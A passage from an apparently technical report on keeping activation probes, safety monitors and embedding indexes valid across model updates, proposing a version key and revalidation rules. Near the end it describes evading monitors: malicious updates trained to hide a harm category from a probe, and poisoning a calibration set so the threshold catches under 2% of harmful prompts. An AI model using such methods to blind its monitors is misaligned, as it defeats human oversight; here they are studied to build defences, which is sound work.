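Fitted maps have to be made anew for each pair of versions. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid the fitting. The developer chooses k reference texts, called anchors, and describes every other text x by its angles to them:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) ), for i = 1, …, k

Here h(x) is the model's vector for the text and h(aᵢ) is its vector for the i-th anchor. If a new version rotates all the vectors by Q, their lengths and dot products stay the same, since Qh(x)·Qh(aᵢ) = h(x)·h(aᵢ), and so the angles do too. The list also has k entries regardless of the model's width, so a probe trained on the angles can run on either version.

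In the two-dimensional example, take a harmful and a harmless French text as anchors and turn the space by 90 degrees:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful anchor | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Harmless anchor | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Harmful English text | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Its angles to the two anchors | 53°, 180° | 53°, 180° |
| Harmless English text | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Its angles to the two anchors | 180°, 53° | 180°, 53° |

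A probe that computes the angle to the harmless anchor minus the angle to the harmful anchor returns 127 for the harmful text and −127 for the harmless text in both versions.

Other changes do not cancel, such as an update that adds (3, 0) to every old vector. The angle probe then gives both English texts a score of 34, so it can't distinguish them. A Procrustes map fitted after subtracting the means would undo this update exactly.

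Bakker and Louizos tested the method between separately trained models. They joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, which avoids matching layers. They used 600 anchors for the safety tasks and 300 for the others. Each model was the target in turn, and the probes came from the other models. Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that worked best on the remaining labelled models, without using labels from the target. The table gives AUROC in percent.

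| Property | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

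On MATH, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 78.0 and the anchored probe 81.8. Chance is 50, so the transferred probe kept 88% of the anchored probe's AUROC above chance. The share was 85% for the safety tasks, 91% for identifying the correct option and 99% for predicting which option the model would choose. These figures depend partly on choosing a good source model. Averaged over all source models, the MATH AUROC was 75.2, which lowers the share to 79%.

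Transfer reduced the probe's performance more when false alarms had to be rare. In a variant of the BeaverTails task, the model judged whether its own response was safe, and the probe predicted the correct judgment. Transfer lowered AUROC from 94.1 to 84.0 and recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 82.2% to 60.5%.

Transfer sometimes failed even though the target model still represented the property. On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the six models, while a probe trained on that model worked well. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for mathematical correctness scored 52.4, while one trained on the model itself scored about 79. Transferred probes for correct trivia answers averaged 94.4 on the same model, so the method can work on this model.

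Weak target models were a recurring problem. On MMLU, probes from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion, close to the 96.0 of a probe trained on the larger model. Probes transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance, but even the smaller model's own probe scored only 68.2.

### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos also compared anchored probes with ordinary ones in their refusal fine-tuning tests on two Qwen2.5 models. Each range in the table covers four settings, two with LoRA and two with QLoRA. The anchored probes used either one layer at a time or six layers joined together, and either the old or the updated version of the model encoded the anchors.

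| Probe | AUROC points lost, 3B model | AUROC points lost, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Anchored, one layer, old anchor vectors | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Anchored, one layer, new anchor vectors | 2.6 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Anchored, six layers, old anchor vectors | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Anchored, six layers, new anchor vectors | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

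The best results came from probes that used six layers and the anchors' old vectors, but this setup doesn't cancel out a rotation. In the two-dimensional example, comparing the new vectors of the English texts with the old anchors gives both texts a score of 53. Encoding the anchors again with the updated version does cancel out a rotation. Doing so improved the one-layer probes in seven of eight settings but made the six-layer probes worse in six of eight, so cancelling rotations can't explain most of the six-layer probes' advantage. The old anchors still worked, which fits the evidence that fine-tuned models mostly keep their parent's coordinates.

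The robustness may come from joining several layers rather than from the anchors. The six-layer probes also started with AUROCs above 99, where a loss of separation lowers the score less. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers would show whether the anchors add anything.

An anchored probe also has to exist before the update. A developer who has only an ordinary probe needs the old labelled examples to train an anchored one on the old version.

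### New labels and what each method preserves

Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who kept the labelled prompts can run them through the new version and fit a new probe without relabelling them. But for properties of the model's own behaviour, such as whether a solution is correct or a response is safe, the developer has to judge the outputs of each version again, so a transferred probe can save more work for these properties.

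Retraining a probe helps only to the extent that the old one has become worse at ranking examples. In 16 sets of probes from Shire and Kim, retraining raised AUROC by a median of 0.002. In Duan's tests, the old probes had lost much more of their ranking ability, and retraining recovered nearly all of it. The retrained probe also needs its own threshold.

| Method | Ranking | False-positive rate | Steering |
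|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Same as the frozen probe | Back on target | Does not apply |
| Realign versions of equal width | Restored in all of Duan's damaged cells | Often off target until reset | Needs a map from old to new |
| Linear map between sizes | Similar accuracy on eight tasks | Needs a new threshold | Good for refusal, uneven across languages |
| Angles to anchors | 85% to 99% of AUROC above chance, with failures | Needs a new threshold | Angles give no direction to add |
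| New probe from labels | Usually the best available | Needs a new threshold | Needs its own test |

Evidence on steering is the most limited. Good results with probes don't show that steering will work, because a direction can stay readable after an update but lose its effect on behaviour. The developer therefore has to add the translated vector to the new version and compare the resulting text with the text produced by a vector computed from that version.

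## How deployed systems record versions, and what a version key must contain

People must notice that a model has changed before they can repair a probe or an index. Database vendors publish detailed instructions for handling a model change, and nearly all tell users to re-encode everything. Developers of activation probes have published much less guidance.

### What vendors tell their users

MongoDB, which documents Voyage AI's embedding models, tells users to regenerate the vectors for a whole collection when they change models, even if the new vectors have the same length and number type as the old ones. Voyage AI advises re-encoding even when users switch between its compatible Voyage 4 models. If MongoDB computes the vectors itself, the user only edits the model name in the index definition. The database then rebuilds the index, and queries use the old one in the meantime. Changing the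 vector length or the quantisation also triggers a rebuild.

Weaviate recommends building a second collection for the new model. The application always uses an alias, a name that the operator can point at either collection, so one command switches to the new model and another switches back. Weaviate also describes adding a second vector to every object in the old collection, but users can't delete such a vector later, so the extra storage is permanent. DataStax's *Migrate to a new embedding model for a collection (HTTP)* has users copy their documents, without the old vectors, to a new collection, and the new model then encodes the source text. This works only for documents whose text is still in the database.

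Google's *Embeddings* describes the vector spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 as incompatible and tells customers who upgrade to re-encode all their data. On OpenAI's forum, a user post in *New embedding models and API updates* warns that vectors are specific to one model and that the newer models need new similarity cutoffs. In *Transitioning to the new embeddings models from ada*, a user reports comparing vectors from text-embedding-ada-002 with vectors of the same length from both newer models, without success. These forum posts aren't official documentation, and the second gives no figures.

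The instructions for switching models are detailed but include little about what to record. Weaviate's advice is a single line: "Track which model versions and configurations you're using". Neo4j lists the original model's identifier and settings as a prerequisite for migration. Users who no longer know them have to find them out before they can claim that search still works as well.

### Probes in production

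In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took vectors from a layer halfway through the model, trained each probe design from 100 random starts, and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. They also recommend storing the vectors on disk, so that developers can try new probe designs without running the model again. The stored vectors depend on the model version as much as a search index does, so a probe trained on them after an update would already be out of date.

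*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes Iris, a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. Iris runs inside two widely used serving programs and has separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies.

There seems to be no public account of how any company moved a production probe to the next version of its model. Shire and Kim state that their study assumes the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen. Developers may retrain their probes for every release, but outsiders can't check whether they do, or whether they retest the probes after smaller updates.

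### Why shape, scores and names are not enough

Systems need a version key because vectors from different model versions often have the same number of dimensions, so a mismatch can go undetected. Both Gemini embedding models return 3,072 numbers by default, and Pinecone lists 1,536 for both text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small. Post-training normally leaves the width of the residual stream unchanged, so a probe trained on a base model has the right dimensions for the chat model's vectors.

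The scores look normal too. A probe returns a number for any vector of the right length, and an index returns its ten nearest documents even if none is relevant. A half-migrated index and a monitor with a drifting threshold therefore keep producing output without an error. An operator could notice a shift in the scores only by comparing them with scores from a known version.

A product can keep its name when the model inside it changes. IBM's *Updating projects and metadata with a new embedding model after upgrading* explains that version 2.4 of its watsonx.data intelligence software replaced the embedding model used by earlier versions. Users have to turn natural-language search off and on again in each existing project so that the software encodes the project's data with the new model. Even a tiny change in a model's version number can make old vectors unusable. In *How should we handle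 updating ML/Sparse Encoding Models?*, a thread on the forum of the search engine OpenSearch, a user asked whether vectors from version 1.0.0 of a model would work with version 1.0.1 and was told that "you cannot use the older vector since we update the model weights". A name is enough to identify a version only if the vendor promises never to change the model behind it, as Anthropic does for its model IDs.

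The remaining option is to store the exact model version's identifier with each vector, probe or index, and compare it with the running model's identifier before every use.

### Whether related versions are close enough

Reuse across versions often works, perhaps because most updates are small and fine-tuned models keep their parent's coordinates. But in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 results, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

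When the version key changes, the system should test an old tool before reusing it. If the two versions are close, the tool will pass. For a monitor, the main cost of the test is running perhaps 1,000 stored prompts through the new model. If a share p of updates damages the monitor and an unnoticed failure costs L, a reliable test is worthwhile when p × L exceeds the cost of the test. If p were 11/18, the share of Shire and Kim's results that failed, the test would be worthwhile if a failure cost more than about 1.6 times as much as the test. Their updates aren't a random sample, so the true share could be much lower. If one update in 20 damaged the monitor, a failure would have to cost more than 20 times as much as running the prompts, which is still a small amount.

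### How far readings move when the weights do not

Even with identical weights, a model can produce slightly different vectors for the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each step rounds down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Graphics processors split sums differently depending on the batch size (the number of inputs they process together), which changes the order of addition.

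*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes on film reviews and text messages at one batch size, then tested them at other batch sizes and in other number formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the 8-billion-parameter models' vectors by about 1% of their length. Float16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors should be 2³ = 8 times smaller, and the vectors moved about an eighth as far.

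The table compares each probe's verdicts on the same input in two runs, for every pair of settings. The middle columns split the inputs by whether the two runs generated the same tokens at the positions Khatri recorded.

| Probe takes its vector from | Verdicts that changed | With the same tokens | With different tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
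| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Nearly all the changed verdicts come from changes in the text. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding can determine which is chosen, and the answers then diverge. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs differed. Accuracy reflects little of this because verdicts change in both directions and the errors cancel. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

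One format failed completely. In float16, some of Gemma-3-4B's values exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504, which made most of its stored vectors invalid.

Film reviews and spam are easier to classify than harmful intent, and Khatri expects safety probes with low false-positive rates to be more sensitive. But Shire and Kim used a 1% threshold in their GPU test, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. Lists of near neighbours are less stable than probe classifications. In bfloat16, a vector's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by about 95% between two runs.

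### The fields, and the evidence for each

The first field identifies the weights with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Shire and Kim pinned every model to the revision hash of its public repository. That hash also covers the configuration, which changed in seven of the 18 updates they numbered, for example in how the model encodes positions or how far back its attention reaches.

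Customers of a closed model can't compute this hash, but they can make a rough substitute by regularly encoding a few fixed texts and comparing the vectors with stored ones. Noise equal to 1% of a vector's length leaves the cosine similarity at about 0.99995. A new generation of the model should lower the similarity far more, but a small update might not. In Tsatsos's preliminary comparison, training by reinforcement learning alone left cosines of at least 0.9998, a difference of at most 2% of the vector's length.

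When the weights differ, lineage determines what to try first. A frozen tool has a reasonable chance of working on a descendant of its model, but very little chance of working on a separately pretrained one. Names don't show lineage reliably, as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 illustrate. If nobody recorded the lineage, Sweeney's coordinate matching can help identify a model's parent.

The tokenizer field has the weakest supporting evidence. The vocabulary of Mistral's chat model grew from 32,000 to 32,768 entries between versions 0.2 and 0.3, and Shire and Kim excluded this update from their main results. A new tokenizer can split the same text differently and so change which vectors a probe averages, but Shire and Kim did not isolate this effect.

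The prompt template matters because the model encodes everything it receives, including text the user never sees. In three of Shire and Kim's nine second-phase updates, the template or default system text changed along with the weights. Embedding models have templates too. Voyage AI's models add different instructions to queries and documents, depending on a setting. Google's older model also used a setting for this, but with the newer one customers write the instruction into the text. The key should also include any rules for building the text, such as Neo4j's instructions for each kind of record, which in one case join a category and a preference with a colon.

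A version key must state how layers are counted and which vector belongs to each layer. Iris's developers count blocks from zero and use the vector entering the block, so a program that takes the vector leaving the same block gets a different one. The key must also state the token position and how the probe combines several tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe that scored a text by a weighted average over its tokens, and it raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts but missed 88% of long attacks. When they used the highest-scoring tokens instead, without changing the training method, the probe missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

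The key should include numerical precision because of failures like Gemma's and because quantisation changes the weights. Batch size and GPU type are worth recording to help explain odd results, but a difference in either is no reason to stop using a tool.

Normalisation has to match as well. For a probe, the key should cover the stored means and standard deviations, since re-estimating them from the wrong prompts can multiply the false-positive rate. For embeddings, it should record whether the vectors have length 1. Google's newer model rescales shortened vectors automatically, but customers of the older one have to rescale them themselves. If they forget, an index that ranks by dot product can give the wrong order. A document vector of length 0.9 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query scores 0.72, ahead of a better match with length 0.7 and a cosine of 0.9, which scores 0.63.

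The key should record the rule used to set the threshold, as well as its value. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms. Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 raised the share of short attacks their main probe design missed from 8.6% to 16.7%. The key should also identify the calibration set, which matters just as much. Iris's developers set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At those thresholds, Iris flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions from another source.

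The calibration set also needs its own hash, because someone could tamper with it. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 stored prompts lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced ten of those prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones and reset the threshold, which rose so far that the monitor caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

If a tool uses a sparse autoencoder, the version key must also include the autoencoder's version. Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, so a feature number identifies a feature only within a particular autoencoder.

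### An example record and a rule for mismatches

This is a complete record, with shortened hashes, for an invented monitor that detects harmful requests. The last column gives the system's response if its running value differs from the recorded one.

| Field | Stored value | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and configuration | 9f3c… | Revalidate or translate, depending on lineage |
| Lineage | Chat model trained from base 41ab… | Translate or refuse if there is no common ancestor |
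| Tokenizer | 5d20… | Revalidate |
| Prompt template | e881…, no default system text | Revalidate |
| Layer | Residual stream entering block 16, counting from 0 | Refuse |
| Tokens | Mean over the user's message | Refuse |
| Precision | bfloat16, not quantised | Revalidate |
| Serving set-up | SGLang, A100 GPU, batches of up to 16 | Log the difference |
| Probe weights | b07d… | Refuse |
| Normalisation | Means and standard deviations, 33fa… | Refuse |
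| Threshold | 2.33, set for 1% false positives | Refuse |
| Calibration set | 1,000 harmless prompts, c45e… | Refuse to reset the threshold |
| Dictionary | None | Refuse |
| Approved versions | 9f3c…, tested on 2 December 2026 | Add a version only after a test |

The system refuses whenever the operator can restore the right value. There is no reason to apply a probe trained on block 16 to block 17.

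If the weights have changed but the lineage is the same, the operator revalidates the monitor by running the stored harmless prompts and a set of labelled harmful ones through the new model. If the false-positive and detection rates are acceptable, the operator adds the new hash to the approved versions. If only the false-positive rate has moved, a new threshold may be enough. The harmful prompts should cover every category the monitor is supposed to catch. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates to hide one category of harm at a time from a probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts passed both an AUROC check and a check on harmless prompts. A test with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three of these attempts.

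A separately pretrained model, or one with a different vector length, needs a map. The operator stores the map with the keys of both versions and its test results, because a map between two versions cannot be assumed to work for a third. Without a tested map, the system refuses to use the vectors across versions. The same rule applies to search, where a tested query adapter or a proven compatible model series counts as a map. It helps to store a key with every vector as well as with the index, because one database can contain vectors from two models. Neo4j warns that this happens if users stop halfway through re-encoding and only restore the old settings.

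Refusing to run a safety monitor would leave the model unguarded, so the operator needs a fallback. The operator can keep the old model in service until the tests are finished, or use a classifier that works on the text instead of the model's vectors. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a language-model classifier at more than 10,000 times that of a probe, so it is better suited to a short gap than to permanent use.

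### Where training mixes versions on purpose

While a transformer generates text, it caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Some reinforcement learning systems change the weights while the model is partway through a long answer. The new version then continues from a cache that the old version computed.

*PipelineRL* (2025) found that keeping the old cache after each update, instead of recomputing it, made the output probabilities diverge only slightly more. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured a divergence of about 0.0007 in next-token probabilities for a 32,000-token text whose cache was ten updates old. This is small, but 5.7 times the divergence from numerical noise alone.

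Developers who mix versions in this way can still track them. *Motif 3* (2026) tagged every generated answer with the version of the weights that produced it, discarded answers more than one update old, and kept the cache. The tags were in effect a version key with a tolerance of one update. *Motif 3* also stored the probabilities that the generating model had assigned to its tokens, and used them to correct for the mismatch during training.

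A larger gap between the cache's version and the model's can cancel the benefit of an update. *CacheReforge* (2026) tested caches from earlier versions of an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B. After 32 updates, the adapter raised the score on a controlled task from 53.84% to 58.79% with a fresh cache, but only to 54.75% with the old one. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the old cache removed the whole improvement. Other updates caused almost no error because they barely affected the cached keys and values. For example, a change to the last layer's MLP block can't alter any key or value, since the model computes all of them earlier. The number of updates between two versions is therefore an imperfect predictor of the error from reusing a cache.

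### Keys that are too fine or too coarse

A system that required batch sizes to match would keep rejecting its own tools, because serving software changes the batch size from moment to moment. Differences in batch size affected about one verdict in 1,300 at the end of the prompt. Requiring full revalidation after every training step would be almost as impractical. Operators who see constant false alarms are likely to switch the check off.

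A key that contains only a product name or a vector length is too loose. It would still match after an upgrade like IBM's, so the system would accept old vectors and users would get worse results without warning. This failure is harder to notice than an unnecessary test. It is therefore safer to record many fields and ignore differences in those that tests have shown to be harmless, because an operator can stop using a field at any time but may be unable to recover one that was never stored.
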